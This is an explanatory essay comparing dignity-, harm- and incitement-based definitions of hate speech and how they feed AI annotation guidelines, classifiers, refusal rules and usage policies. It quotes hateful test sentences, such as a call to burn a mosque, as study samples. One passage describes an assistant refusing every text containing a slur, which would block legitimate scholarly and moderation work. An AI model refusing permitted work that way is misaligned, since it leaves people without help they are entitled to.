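# How hate speech is defined, and what the definitions do in AI refusal rules and classifiers

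## What is being defined, and where does a definition act in an AI system?

Hate speech is, roughly, speech that attacks people because of a trait such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. Most developed democracies have laws against it, with the United States as the notable exception. The large social media platforms and the companies that build AI models forbid it in their rules. These rules differ on what makes it wrong, and there are three competing conceptions. On a dignity-based conception, hate speech attacks the standing of a group's members as equals in society. On a harm-based conception, it injures its targets, either through what it causes or in the act of being said, much as a "Whites Only" sign discriminates just by hanging on the door. On an incitement-based conception, it urges or stirs its audience to hatred, discrimination or violence against a group. All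 three need a list of protected characteristics, which are the traits a rule forbids attacking people for.

The term "hate speech" is newer than the laws against it. In the two-part article *What Is Hate Speech?*, the philosopher Alexander Brown (2017) credits the term to American legal scholars of the late 1980s, including Mari Matsuda, who used it mainly to mean racist insults. The press, the platforms and the public then adopted the term and greatly broadened its meaning. Brown also argues that the term is misleading, because hate speech need not involve hatred. A politician who calls for the expulsion of a minority to win votes may feel nothing about that minority.

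"Hate speech" both describes and condemns. Nobody can sincerely call a remark hate speech and say there is nothing wrong with it, so whoever defines the term also decides which speech deserves censure. This makes the term useful for attacking opponents. The second part of Brown's *What Is Hate Speech?* mentions two Kenyan politicians, Moses Kuria and Junet Mohamed, whom the police arrested on suspicion of inciting hatred. Each said that he was innocent and the other was guilty, and the courts acquitted both. Brown also warns that an oppressive government may use the term to silence people it merely disagrees with.

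### Six test sentences

Definitions are easier to compare on fixed examples. These six will serve throughout:

- (A) "Serve your country, burn down a mosque."
- (B) "Arabs out of France."
- (C) A claim that a named group is inherently inferior.
- (D) A coded phrase with a harmless literal sense.
- (E) A true statistic about a group's crime rate.
- (F) A slur that a member of the group uses of himself.

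The first two come from the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's 2012 list of utterances that various countries have punished or tried to punish. The article *Hate Speech* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces the list. C is modelled on another of its items, a sentence that declares Black people inferior by nature and would bar them from respectable neighbourhoods. D is a dog whistle, an expression with a harmless meaning for most hearers and a second, hostile one for some. E states a fact, but Brown thinks that ordinary speakers count some true statistics as hate speech when they give a misleading picture of a group. F is included because many people see nothing to condemn in that use of the word, even though the word is very ugly.

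### Four bases for a definition

In a 2012 interview quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American legal scholar Robert Post named four possible bases for a definition of hate speech: the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys (its content), its intrinsic properties, by which he meant the kinds of words it uses, and its connection to dignity. The encyclopedia describes problems with each.

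Some definitions are based on harm. The philosopher Susan Brison defines hate speech as speech that vilifies people on grounds such as race or religion and that does one of three further things: it vilifies them face to face, creates a hostile or intimidating environment, or libels the group. Sentence B, on a poster, would probably qualify because it creates a hostile environment. The encyclopedia offers "Only French nationals should occupy France" as a milder sentence with roughly the same content. This sentence is neither a face-to-face attack nor a libel, so whether it qualifies depends on how likely it is to intimidate anyone, which no one can judge from the words alone. It is doubtful that the two sentences are equivalent, since many Arabs are French nationals, but a better example would raise the same difficulty.

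A definition by content avoids this, because it treats the polite and the crude version alike. Parekh defines hate speech this way, as speech that expresses, encourages, stirs up or incites hatred against a group. His definition suits sentence C well, where the idea is offensive in any tone. Its weak point is the verb "expresses", which could refer to a feeling in the speaker or one that the words tend to produce in the hearer. The definition must also leave room for fierce but legitimate argument. Post would draw the line by the prevailing social norms about what is outrageous and what is respectful. A minority with little influence over those norms may fairly object that others then set the terms on which it can complain.

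A definition based on intrinsic properties is the easiest to apply, since a list of slurs would be nearly enough. But the list would miss B and D, which contain no slur, and would wrongly catch F. Both errors occur because the test depends on which words appear, regardless of how someone uses them.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron prefers dignity, meaning a person's standing as a social equal, as the basis for defining hate speech. The main concern in the encyclopedia is that this basis may be too broad, because much contentious political speech also questions some group's standing.

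Post's four bases do not correspond exactly to the three conceptions. His "harm" includes violence and discrimination, which other people commit, so it combines the injury to the target with the effect on an audience. These are better kept apart, if only because the evidence for them is so different. Incitement can rest on content (what the speaker urges) or on effect (what the audience is likely to do). Intrinsic properties, such as a list of words, help a reader spot hate speech but hardly explain why it is wrong. Most real definitions mix the bases. The international convention against racial discrimination, for example, uses both content and harmful consequences. Post thought a definition was justified if it achieved what its makers wanted with acceptable drawbacks, and he did not think hate speech had an essence to discover.

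### One disputed concept, or several?

Why has nobody settled the matter? There are two well-known explanations, and writers on hate speech often confuse them.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie held that some concepts, such as art and democracy, involve their users in endless disputes about their proper use. He thought these disputes were genuine and sustained by respectable arguments, although no argument could end them. He compared them to an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" and try to convert everybody else.

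Gallie set out seven conditions. People must use the concept to credit something as a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, people must be able to rank its parts in different orders, and it must be open to change in unforeseeable ways. Users must also know that others contest their use of the concept, and must defend it against them. Gallie saw that these five conditions could be met even when people were confusedly using one word for two different concepts, so he added two more. All the users must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or develops what was good in that exemplar.

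Hate speech fits this scheme only in part. The term expresses a value judgment, its elements can be ranked in different orders, and its users argue over it. It even has exemplars of a sort. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, the opening chapter of a book on borderline cases, gives the comparison of Jews to rats and the denial of the Holocaust as instances from which competent speakers reason to new ones. But hate speech is not an achievement, and it is hard to see what arguing over the word would perfect. The theory itself is also in doubt. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a book-length study of Gallie's thesis, judges that attempts to make a firm case that such concepts exist have arguably failed.

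Brown's is the other explanation, that the term is systematically ambiguous, with several meanings related like members of a family. To say that people disagree about the correct definition, he points out, is to allow that one of them may be correct. He reaches his view by asking what people use the term for. They use it to pick out speech that harms the already disadvantaged, divides a diverse society, undermines equal citizenship, breaks the norms of civility, or runs against democratic values. Each use favours a different definition. Scholars concerned with injury to victims focus on slurs and face-to-face insults; Waldron, concerned with equal standing, focuses on group libel; writers who worry about threats to democracy speak of incitement. Joining all these with "or" doesn't help, because speakers keep applying the term to things that are not yet on the list.

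The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brown's view but also calls the term essentially contested, in Gallie's sense. The two views differ when one person calls sentence E hate speech and another denies it. On Gallie's account they contradict each other, but on Brown's they may both be right, because one is talking about harm to a disadvantaged group and the other about incitement. It then makes sense to ask each of them which question they were answering. Brown's account seems to fit better, at least for disagreements that arise because people want the definition for different purposes.

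The family resemblance account does not help a rule-writer much. *Cancel Culture*, an editorial about another disputed term, objects that such accounts never explain why some resemblances count and others do not. Brown partly answers this by saying that people learn the term from clear examples and other speakers' corrections, which keeps usage reasonably consistent. That may be true of conversation, but Brown accepts that the law should aim for clear boundaries and a single meaning when it defines offences, so that people can predict when they will be liable. A written rule for an AI system needs similar clarity.

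Free Speech Debate's *Why hate speech should not be banned* argues from the differences between national laws that there is no single category of hate speech to ban. Britain bans threatening and insulting speech, Germany bans speech that violates a group's dignity, and India and Israel ban speech that hurts religious feelings. These laws do differ, but that is an objection only to rules that forbid "hate speech" without specifying what it means. A rule that names the particular thing it forbids can stand even if other rules forbid something else.

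### Six contested premises

Such a rule must still take sides. A contested premise is an assumption that a definition needs and that reasonable people dispute. Six of them matter most:

1. Whether the wrong lies in the content of the speech, in its effect or in the speaker's intention.
2. Whether the speech must be likely to cause harm.
3. Whether manner matters, so that a crude sentence may be hate speech and a courteous one with the same message not.
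4. Whether the rule protects all groups alike, dominant groups included.
5. Whose reading counts: the speaker's, the target's or an observer's.
6. Whether truth excuses.

How sentence E is classified depends largely on the last of these. F is innocent if the speaker's reading counts, but less clearly so if an observer sees only the word. D also depends on whose reading counts, but in a different way, since most observers will notice nothing. For the fourth premise, *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* raises the question of whether it is hate speech when a Black person calls a White person a "white devil". If a definition leaves any of these questions open, whoever applies it has to answer them, and two people may well answer differently.

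### Where a definition acts

A definition of hate speech can act in four places in an AI system: annotation guidelines, classifiers, refusal rules and usage policies. Annotation guidelines are instructions for annotators, the people who label texts used to train or test a classifier. A classifier is a model that labels or scores a text as belonging to a category such as hate. It usually learns the definition from the annotators' labels, but a policy-conditioned classifier takes the written definition as input with each text, so its owner can change the definition without retraining the classifier. A refusal rule is a developer's written instruction about what its assistant must decline to write. The usage policy is the part of the contract that sets out what customers may not do with the model.

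The four may disagree. Suppose the guidelines don't cover whether a true statement can be hateful, and most annotators mark sentence E as hateful. The classifier learns to flag crime statistics. The refusal rule, which another team wrote, allows factual answers, so the assistant gives a correct figure and the classifier blocks it. Now suppose the classifier lets such figures through, and a customer collects fifty of them, all accurate, for a leaflet against immigrants. No single answer broke the refusal rule, but the customer may have broken the usage policy, which covers the purpose as well as the text. Anyone who complains that "the AI" has the wrong definition of hate speech therefore needs to specify which of the four is at fault.

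Another reason to keep them apart, and to keep them all apart from the law, is that banning a sentence, removing a post and declining to write a text are different acts. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* distinguishes a legal concept of hate speech, tied to legal sanctions, from an ordinary one, tied to social sanctions such as removal from a platform. Meta, which owns Facebook, divides its staff along this line, with some teams handling speech that is unlawful in each country and others handling lawful speech that breaks the company's rules. In 2022 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, recommended a graded response, with criminal law for some hate speech, civil or administrative law for other cases, and education, support for victims and counterspeech for less serious forms.

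Refusal by an assistant has no obvious place on that scale. One argument for a low threshold is that refusal punishes nobody, removes nothing already published, and leaves the person who asked free to write the sentence himself. But the assistant must usually decide before there is any audience, and often without knowing who is asking or why, so it lacks most of the facts a court would use to judge likely harm or intention. Legitimate requests are also fairly common. *Conceptual Frontiers* prints slurs in full because its subject is which of them count as hate speech, and it names judges, legislators and the platforms themselves as people who may have good reason to quote them. An assistant that declined every text containing a slur could not have helped to write that book, and could not help a moderator draft the examples for a rule against slurs.

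## Is hate speech an attack on dignity?

The best-known case for understanding hate speech as an attack on dignity is Jeremy Waldron's book *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). Waldron wrote it partly to show American readers why other democracies have hate speech laws. By dignity he means a person's social standing, not a feeling, so it doesn't depend on how proud or wretched the person feels.

### Waldron's argument

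Waldron thinks justice requires more than equal legal rights. A Muslim family in a European town may have the same rights as everybody else, but they should also be able to go to work, to the shops and to school without wondering whether people will turn them away or attack them. Waldron calls this assurance. It is a public good, like clean air, because everyone helps to supply it and everyone benefits. People mostly provide it without saying anything, by behaving normally towards their neighbours and not putting up notices in shop windows about who may come in.

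If flyers reading "Muslims Out!" appear around the town, the family learn that some of their neighbours want them gone. Others who want them gone learn that they have company, which may make them bolder. Since assurance depends on what people see and hear every day, Waldron thinks a few incidents can do disproportionate damage to it. He is therefore more concerned with things that stay in view, such as posters, leaflets and web pages, than with insults shouted in the street. He compares these lasting displays to pollution. Governments limit exhaust fumes without asking whether a particular car made anybody ill, and he thinks it is likewise wrong to demand proof that a particular flyer ruined anybody's standing.

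Waldron borrows the idea of assurance from the political philosopher John Rawls, but Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, points out that they use it differently. Rawls thought people needed assurance that others would obey just institutions, because otherwise those who disobeyed could exploit those who obeyed. Waldron seems to value the sense of security for its own sake.

Waldron's legal model for hate speech is group libel. In an ordinary libel case, one person sues over a false statement that damages his reputation. Waldron draws instead on an older crime of libel, which the state prosecuted to protect public order. He approves of *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had distributed racist leaflets in Chicago, although few American lawyers now regard the decision as good law. In Waldron's theory, the law protects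 the standing of each member of a group, not a reputation belonging to the group itself. A libeller can attack every member's standing at once by associating the trait they share with something disgraceful.

### Dignity and offence

Waldron does not want the law to protect anyone from offence. Where several religions live side by side, each creed outrages followers of the others, so religious freedom could not survive a right not to be offended. Offence is a feeling, whereas losing dignity means losing standing in society, so someone can suffer an attack on their dignity without being upset by it. Waldron would let people attack a belief as fiercely as they like, provided they do not attack the standing of those who hold it. He concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that the Danish newspaper cartoons of 2005, which depicted Muhammad as a terrorist, were offensive to Muslims but did not attack their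 dignity.

The political philosopher Maxime Lepoutre, in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, accepts that offence and indignity differ but doubts that anyone can reliably tell them apart. The natural way to find out whether a cartoon attacks Muslims' standing is to ask Muslims how they took it. They may report shock, humiliation and a feeling of not belonging, but people who are merely offended may report the same. Distinguishing attacks on a belief from attacks on believers doesn't help much either. Muslims take Muhammad's life as an example to follow, so a cartoonist who draws him as a terrorist can seem to imply that they aspire to terrorism. Waldron calls arguments of this kind irresponsible, which fits badly with his own advice to consider what hate speech is like for its targets.

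Lepoutre is right about the cartoons, but they are a hard case, unlike "Muslims Out!" Many useful legal concepts, such as negligence, also have vague borders. The vagueness matters more when the consequences for the speaker are severe, such as prison.

### Human dignity, civic dignity and a right to recognition

Waldron uses "dignity" to mean a person's status as a full and equal member of a particular society. Brown, in *Hate Speech Law*, treats this "civic dignity" separately from human dignity, the worth that anybody has as a human being, which he classes with basic moral concerns such as health and security. A tourist has human dignity but not civic dignity in the country he is visiting, and the same may be true of an asylum seeker.

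In a 2018 article Brown used the distinction to work out when the target of face-to-face or personally addressed hate speech should be able to sue. The law professor Steven Heyman, in *When Is Hate Speech Wrongful?*, sets out Brown's test for what he calls degradation. It has four conditions:

1. The speaker intentionally denied the target's human worth or civic status, or judged it inferior.
2. The speaker had the authority or standing to do so.
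3. The target felt degraded as a result.
4. The target lost composure, if only for a moment.

When other people are present, degradation may become the graver wrong of humiliation.

Heyman thinks the last three conditions exclude some of the worst cases. In one example, which Brown takes from the philosopher Ishani Maitra, a man on a crowded subway train shouts at an Arab woman that she is a terrorist and should go home. Brown says that the other passengers lend the man authority if they could reasonably object but stay silent. If the two were alone in the carriage, the attack would be just as bad, and probably more frightening, but nobody would be there to lend him authority. A lone man who burns a cross on a Black family's lawn may also have no authority. And a woman who keeps her composure and self-respect would get no protection under Brown's test, however vicious the abuse.

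Heyman's own, simpler view is that everyone has a right to be recognized as a person and as a member of the community, and that other individuals as well as the state must respect this right. On this view, someone who publicly refuses that recognition violates the right. He compares this with the law on offensive touching, where the victim must know that someone has violated her dignity but need not come to think that she is worth less.

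Simpson objects that refusing a person recognition may not change their status. He imagines a man who treats a mixed-ethnicity couple at his workplace as an early nineteenth-century bigot would have. The man behaves appallingly, but the law and most of their fellow citizens regard the couple as equals, so he is mistaken about their status. Heyman can reply that the refusal itself is wrong, whether or not it lowers anyone's status. This seems a good reply to the question of what makes the speech wrong, but Simpson is asking what would justify a general ban, and he thinks that wrongs which harm nobody provide only a weak reason for one. He allows that his objection may not defeat Heyman's narrower claim that the right to free speech does not extend to violations of other people's rights.

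### Does hate speech lower anyone's standing?

Simpson makes a similar objection to Waldron. Acting against a woman's dignity may mean expressing the view that she is inferior, or actually lowering her position in society. Any hateful leaflet expresses that view, but Simpson thinks only lowering her position could justify a ban.

Simpson finds two arguments in Waldron that hate speech does damage people's dignity. The first is that hate speech laws will gradually help make a society less prejudiced. Simpson thinks this possible, but social hierarchies also depend on institutions and money, and he sees no evidence that hate speech is an important cause of them rather than a by-product. The second is that hate speech immediately deprives people of their security. Simpson answers that their neighbours' contempt makes them insecure, and a hateful leaflet only reveals it. He imagines a woman so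 sheltered that she never discovers the prejudice against her, and it would be odd to say that her standing was secure until somebody handed her a leaflet.

This last reply covers only the effect on the targets. Waldron also thought that hateful posters reassure other bigots that they are not alone. That could change how people behave even if the targets learned nothing new from the posters, but whether it does is again a question of evidence.

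Some readers deny that Waldron needs such evidence. Lepoutre takes him to be saying mainly that a public declaration that a group does not belong is itself the breach of assurance, whatever happens afterwards. Simpson finds this implausible, because insecurity is an effect that speech has on people. Waldron's own language supports both readings. He sometimes writes as if the speech were the harm, but he also calls it a "slow-acting poison", and a poison works by its effects. He is easiest to defend if he claims only that hate speech tends to damage assurance, though that claim still needs some evidence. Traditional libel law similarly required the claimant to show that a statement was likely to injure his reputation, but not that it had done so.

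The philosopher Chris Bousquet gives the fullest answer to Simpson in *Words That Harm* (2022). He argues that a person's standing consists partly of how other people speak of her and treat her, so each public denial of that standing directly reduces it a little. If a teacher promises that all her pupils are equals and then lets some denigrate others for their race, her promise means little. It also doesn't matter much that one speaker has a small effect. A single restaurant that turns away Black customers hardly alters their position in a city full of restaurants, but nobody thinks that is a reason to permit it. Bousquet cites a 2019 American survey in which 61 percent of Asian, 52 percent of Black and 46 percent of Latino Americans said they had been subjected to racial slurs or jokes. If these figures are right, Simpson's example of an isolated bigot in a workplace does not represent the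 problem well.

Bousquet also argues, following the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, that hate speech changes what other people feel free to do. A man who shouts a slur on a bus makes it a little more acceptable for the next man to do so. Some evidence supports this argument. A 2018 study by the political scientist Brian Schaffner found that people who had read Donald Trump's prejudiced campaign remarks were more likely to write offensive things about the groups he had targeted and about other groups. In a 2020 study, prejudiced people tended to keep quiet until members of the elite expressed prejudice.

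Bousquet is less convincing when he suggests that a government which fails to stop hate speakers gives them authority over other people's status, much as a teacher gives a bossy pupil authority by letting him hand out tasks. A government that permits horoscopes has not given astrologers authority over anything. The argument from accumulation does not need this step, and Bousquet himself doubts that hate speakers require authority. The restaurant comparison is also imperfect, since the customer has lost his meal whatever anyone else thinks of him, while the effect of a leaflet depends on how people respond to it. The two studies concern speech by prominent people and what others then said, so they don't show that an anonymous flyer lowers anyone's standing or that a ban would restore it. Bousquet has made it plausible that a great deal of hate speech, taken together, lowers the standing of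 its targets, but nobody seems to know by how much.

### Two objections to banning it

A person can accept Waldron's account of the wrong that hate speech does and still oppose the laws he defends. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in his foreword to the collection *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009), argued that a majority may impose a law on dissenters only if the dissenters have had a fair chance to speak against it. For example, a man who believes that one race is inferior will oppose a law against racial discrimination in hiring for that reason. If the state forbids him to state his reason, it makes him obey a law he was not free to oppose in his own terms, which weakens its right to enforce that law against him.

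Waldron replied that legitimacy comes in degrees. British law on stirring up racial hatred, for example, applies to threatening, abusive or insulting words, so an opponent of the discrimination laws can still argue against them in moderate language. It is also hard to believe that British employers with racist opinions no longer have a duty to obey the discrimination laws. This seems a sufficient answer to Dworkin, but to allow moderate dissent, Waldron has to permit some of the speech that his own argument condemns. Test sentence C, the claim that a named group is inherently inferior, denies people's standing just as clearly in measured prose as in a crude slogan. Bousquet cites the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates, who thinks that a calm assertion of inferiority is often more devastating than an angry slur. A company that declines to write sentence C for a customer does not face the same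 difficulty, because Dworkin objects to coercion by the state.

Lepoutre accepts nearly all of Waldron's account of the harm and disputes only his remedy, which is to ban hate speech. Bans silence people on matters they care about deeply, as Waldron admits, and many of those people already feel that mainstream politicians ignore them. A remedy that protected the targets with less harm to speakers would be better. The obvious alternative is counterspeech, which means answering hate speech with more speech, but the targets are badly placed to provide it. Someone who hears that society does not want her cannot settle the matter by saying that it does, because she has no authority to speak for society.

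A government minister does have that authority. Following the political theorist Corey Brettschneider, Lepoutre wants the state to do much of the answering, through statements by officials, monuments, schools and grants to civil rights groups. His main example is from the French Senate in 2015. Christiane Taubira, the justice minister, responded to an attack from David Rachline of the far-right Front National by denouncing his party's search for scapegoats. Most of the chamber stood to applaud her. Waldron had dismissed government billboards about justice as "creepy". Lepoutre asks whether Waldron would say the same of the anti-racism banners at football matches.

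The Taubira example proves less than Lepoutre wants. France has hate speech laws, as he acknowledges, so the scene cannot show how well counterspeech would work without them. Rachline had been complaining about humane treatment for criminals, whom he called thugs, which was not obviously hate speech. Officials also cannot answer every poster and web page the way a minister can answer a senator. They may also condemn the wrong people, as when several prominent Republicans called the slogan "Black Lives Matter" racist. Lepoutre answers this last objection well. A government that misdirects its speech would probably misdirect its bans too, and people it has only criticised can still reply.

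### How far does the definition reach?

The definition's breadth is a problem whatever remedy one prefers. If a politician proposes to ban headscarves in schools, or to deny welfare to noncitizen immigrants, opponents will say the proposal makes a group second-class, and supporters will deny it. If hate speech is any speech that denies a group equal standing, whoever applies the definition has to settle that political dispute before deciding whether the proposal is hate speech. In its 2013 *Whatcott* decision, Canada's Supreme Court struck the words "affronts the dignity of" from a provincial ban, partly because they covered too much speech.

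Bousquet would narrow the definition to utterances that express, openly or by implication, a belief with four features: it is false, it attributes a defect to members of a marginalised racial group, it treats the defect as inherent in membership, and it would be a strong reason to exclude them if it were true. An argument against headscarves that appeals to secular schooling lacks these features. An argument that Muslims are violent by nature has them, if Muslims count as a racial group, as they do in Bousquet's examples. This definition is an improvement because it focuses on the reason for a policy rather than the policy itself, but it fails when the speaker gives no reason.

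Sentence C is the easiest test sentence because it denies human dignity outright and has all of Bousquet's features. Sentence B, "Arabs out of France", gives no reason and mentions no defect, so on Bousquet's account a reader has to supply one. On Waldron's account it is still a clear case, because it tells Arabs, including French citizens, that they do not belong. The milder "Only French nationals should occupy France" is harsh towards foreigners, but it does not attack the civic dignity of French Arabs. The dignity-based conception therefore has a reason other than tone to treat the two sentences differently.

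Sentence A, "Serve your country, burn down a mosque", also counts as an attack on dignity. Although it refers to a building, it presents Muslims as enemies of a country to which many of them belong, and nobody would mistake it for criticism of Islamic doctrine. Still, dignity seems a roundabout explanation of what is wrong with the sentence, because the obvious worry is that somebody will burn down a mosque.

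### Which premises does it settle?

On this conception, the speaker need not feel hatred, and nobody has to prove that a particular utterance did harm. Readers of Waldron disagree about whether his claim is causal, so it is unsettled whether the wrong lies in the content of the speech or in its effect. It is also unsettled whether the speaker's manner matters. The theory gives no reason to excuse a courteous version of sentence C, but Waldron's reply to Dworkin depends on excusing some courteous versions.

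Most defenders lean towards a rule that protects vulnerable groups rather than all groups alike. Lepoutre and Bousquet both include vulnerability in their definitions, and a secure majority seldom has reason to doubt its standing. Under such a rule, someone has to decide which groups are vulnerable and revise the decision as circumstances change. Because vulnerability can change, Bousquet expects that hate speech laws may one day be unnecessary.

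Waldron wants an objective test, which in practice means asking how a reasonable observer would read the speech. The dispute over the Danish cartoons shows how far observers can differ about what is reasonable.

The libel model suggests that truth should be a defence, and falsity is one of Bousquet's four features, so a bare crime statistic such as sentence E would normally not count as hate speech. But under the Illinois libel law in *Beauharnais*, truth was a defence only if the speaker had also published with good motives and for justifiable ends.

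## Is hate speech defined by the harm it does?

Waldron's account of dignity excludes the target's feelings. The harm-based conception includes them, along with anything else that happens to the people attacked. It has two versions. On the causal version, hate speech causes harm, such as fear or depression, so applying it requires evidence of that harm. On the constitutive version, hate speech is itself a harmful act, like refusing a woman a hotel room because of her race, and it could wrong its target even if she felt nothing.

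### Speech that causes injury

The best-known statement of the causal version is *Words That Wound* (1993), a collection of essays by four American legal scholars, Mari Matsuda, Charles Lawrence, Richard Delgado and Kimberlé Crenshaw. They wrote about what they called assaultive speech, words used "as weapons to ambush, terrorize, wound, humiliate, and degrade". Lawrence argued that the injury is direct and immediate, and Delgado stressed mental and emotional distress. Matsuda, who wanted the law to protect only historically subordinated groups, also wrote that targets later change their behaviour to avoid further abuse, and so take less part in public life.

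An insult shouted from a passing car is assaultive in this sense. The Ku Klux Klan's newsletter, which white people write for other white people, is what the philosopher Rae Langton calls propagandistic speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same words can be both. A racist leaflet meant for sympathisers acts as an insult to a Black woman who finds it in her letterbox, and reports of a street insult can spread its message to people who weren't there.

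Brison's three-part definition covers both kinds. Face-to-face vilification is assaultive and group libel is mostly propagandistic, and either can make an environment hostile. By "harm" Brison means what the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg meant, a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Being upset is not enough, but a man who stops going to his mosque because of abuse has been harmed, because he has lost something that matters to him. Only the clause about a hostile environment depends on the effect of the speech. The other two clauses describe kinds of speech that Brison takes to be harmful, so a judge could apply them without measuring any harm.

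Hate speech might also harm several different interests. Brown treats health, autonomy, security and non-subordination as separate grounds for hate speech laws. The recent quantitative studies of targets deal mainly with health, especially depression.

### What happens to the targets

Gelber and McNamara's *Anti-Vilification Laws and Public Racism in Australia* draws on interviews with 101 people from 13 Indigenous, ethnic and religious groups. The interviewees described fear, hurt, lower self-esteem and a sense of exclusion, and some had changed how they lived. One now spoke only English in public, and another was unwilling to identify with their ethnicity at work. Many of them faced abuse routinely, and it hurt even when it was not crude. A member of the public told a man originally from Afghanistan, at his place of business, "go back to your country … you do not belong to us". Their *Evidencing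 the harms of hate speech* (2016) compares the interviewees' accounts with the harms scholars had alleged and finds a close match.

Interviews like these are good evidence about the kinds of harm people suffer, including kinds a researcher might not think to ask about. They cannot show how common the harms are, or separate the effects of abuse from those of other discrimination the same people face. Some interviewees were active on behalf of their communities, and may have had more to say about racism than other members would.

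*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021 to estimate the size of the effects. In two experiments with 187 participants in all, people who saw hateful content reported more depressive symptoms than people who did not, with a standardised difference of 1.1 (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.42). If the scores follow a normal curve, the average exposed person had more symptoms than about 86 percent of the comparison group. Five correlational studies with 1,933 participants gave a much smaller difference of 0.27 (0.01 to 0.53), which by the same calculation puts the average exposed person above about 61 percent of the comparison group.

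The experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers decided who saw hateful content. But small experiments often exaggerate effects, and a rise in reported symptoms falls far short of clinical depression. The correlational studies used larger samples, but depressed people may come across more hateful content or remember more of it.

Other results were weaker. Correlational studies linked exposure to slightly lower life satisfaction, and two experiments found that it reduced trust between Muslims and non-Muslims. Three experiments found no reliable effect on whether members of minorities felt discriminated against. Only 10 of the 55 studies clearly exposed members of a minority, so much of this research is about bystanders. Madriaza and colleagues call their results exploratory.

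Following the same people over time helps with some of these problems. Tynes, McGee and English (2025), in *Adolescents’ Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes*, asked 141 Black American adolescents to complete a short daily survey for a week in December 2020. More online racial discrimination on one day predicted more depressive symptoms the next day (a coefficient of 0.30, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.16 to 0.48) and more anxiety (0.19, from 0.01 to 0.38). Positive messages about their race predicted neither. The analysis followed changes within each adolescent and allowed for the previous day's symptoms, so the result cannot simply reflect that unhappy teenagers generally report more racism. Something else that varies from day to day, such as time spent online, might still explain it.

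The association looks weaker over a longer period. In *Identifying online racism*, Gibson, Knox and colleagues (2026) analysed data from the 135 Black adolescents, out of an original 547, who answered two surveys a year apart. Adolescents who reported a larger increase in online racism, whether against themselves or against other Black people, were slightly more depressed at the end of the year, after the researchers allowed for depression at the start (coefficients of 0.05 and 0.03). The researchers found no significant association for videos of violence against Black people, although Tynes and colleagues had found one from day to day.

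In the longer study, Gibson and colleagues calculated the change in exposure partly from the same second survey that measured the later depression, so they cannot tell whether racism made the adolescents depressed or depression made them notice more racism. The two studies are also not independent, since both took their participants from the National Survey of Critical Digital Literacy.

Findings about Black American teenagers may not carry over to other groups. *Is exposure to online misogyny associated with mental health outcomes in girls*, a systematic review of longitudinal studies, describes the evidence as mixed. Several of the studies it covers are about sexual harassment or pornography, which overlap with hate speech against women but differ from it.

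### Whose harm, and from what cause?

*Listen to Me! Target Perceptions of Digital Hate*, a review of research on targets, notes that the consequences of an attack vary with how severe each person takes it to be. If hate speech had to cause actual harm, whether a slur counted would depend on whether it upset the person it was aimed at. People would also lose protection by learning to put up with abuse.

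The usual reply is to ask how the speech would affect a reasonable person. Gelber and McNamara defend a version of this test in Australia's federal law, which considers whether speech could offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate a reasonable member of the targeted group. They think outsiders are poorly placed to judge what racist abuse is like. The test solves the problem of the two brothers, but it replaces evidence of harm with a judgment about what it is reasonable to feel. And because it includes speech that could "offend", it covers the hurt feelings that Waldron wanted to exclude.

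Causation is harder to establish. *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research* (Matthes, Koban and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 reviews of research on online hate and related behaviour and found consistent calls for more experiments and longitudinal studies. Experiments are limited because researchers cannot ethically expose teenagers to years of racist abuse, and events outside the laboratory seldom involve speech alone. For example, *The shadow of fear* used a national survey that was already under way when white nationalists rallied in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. It reports that Black Americans felt more stress about becoming victims of hate crime after the rally, while Hispanic and Asian Americans did not. But the events in Charlottesville included a vehicle attack, and hate crimes against Black people increased for two weeks afterwards, so respondents had reason to fear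 violence as well as speech.

Defenders of the causal version can use Waldron's comparison with exhaust fumes, which governments limit without proof of harm in each case. The comparison is fair, and there is reasonably good evidence that racist abuse often hurts the people it targets. The evidence is much weaker for propaganda that its targets seldom see, and nobody can use it to predict how much harm a particular sentence will do.

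If hate speech were defined as speech that harms, researchers also couldn't test whether it is harmful, because it would be harmful by definition. They must first identify it in some other way. Madriaza and colleagues identified it by content, as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of a protected characteristic. Harm may be the best reason for a rule against hate speech, but the rule will probably have to describe the speech in other terms.

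### Speech that is itself a harmful act

McGowan thinks that arguments about effects end in stalemate, with one side listing the harms of hate speech and the other the harms of restricting it. She proposes asking instead what the speech does in itself, and uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts and perlocutionary effects. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or promising. A perlocutionary effect is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as fear in someone who hears a ghost story.

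Suppose a hotel owner hangs up a "Whites Only" sign. Black travellers who read it may feel humiliated, and white guests may become more willing to discriminate. Besides having these effects, the sign makes a rule that Black people may not stay at the hotel. The rule exists even if no Black traveller passes by that week. McGowan calls a speech act that makes a rule an exercitive, a term she adapts from Austin. American law already treats such a sign as illegal discrimination. McGowan argues that some hate speech enacts discriminatory rules in a similar way, so the law could restrict it as discrimination without first weighing its effects. Langton makes a related claim that speech can rank a group as inferior, make discrimination against it seem legitimate, and silence its members.

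An obvious difference is that the owner controls the hotel. If a passer-by chalked "Whites Only" on the wall, the hotel's rules would not change. Most people who shout slurs are more like the passer-by, and it is not clear how they could subordinate anyone.

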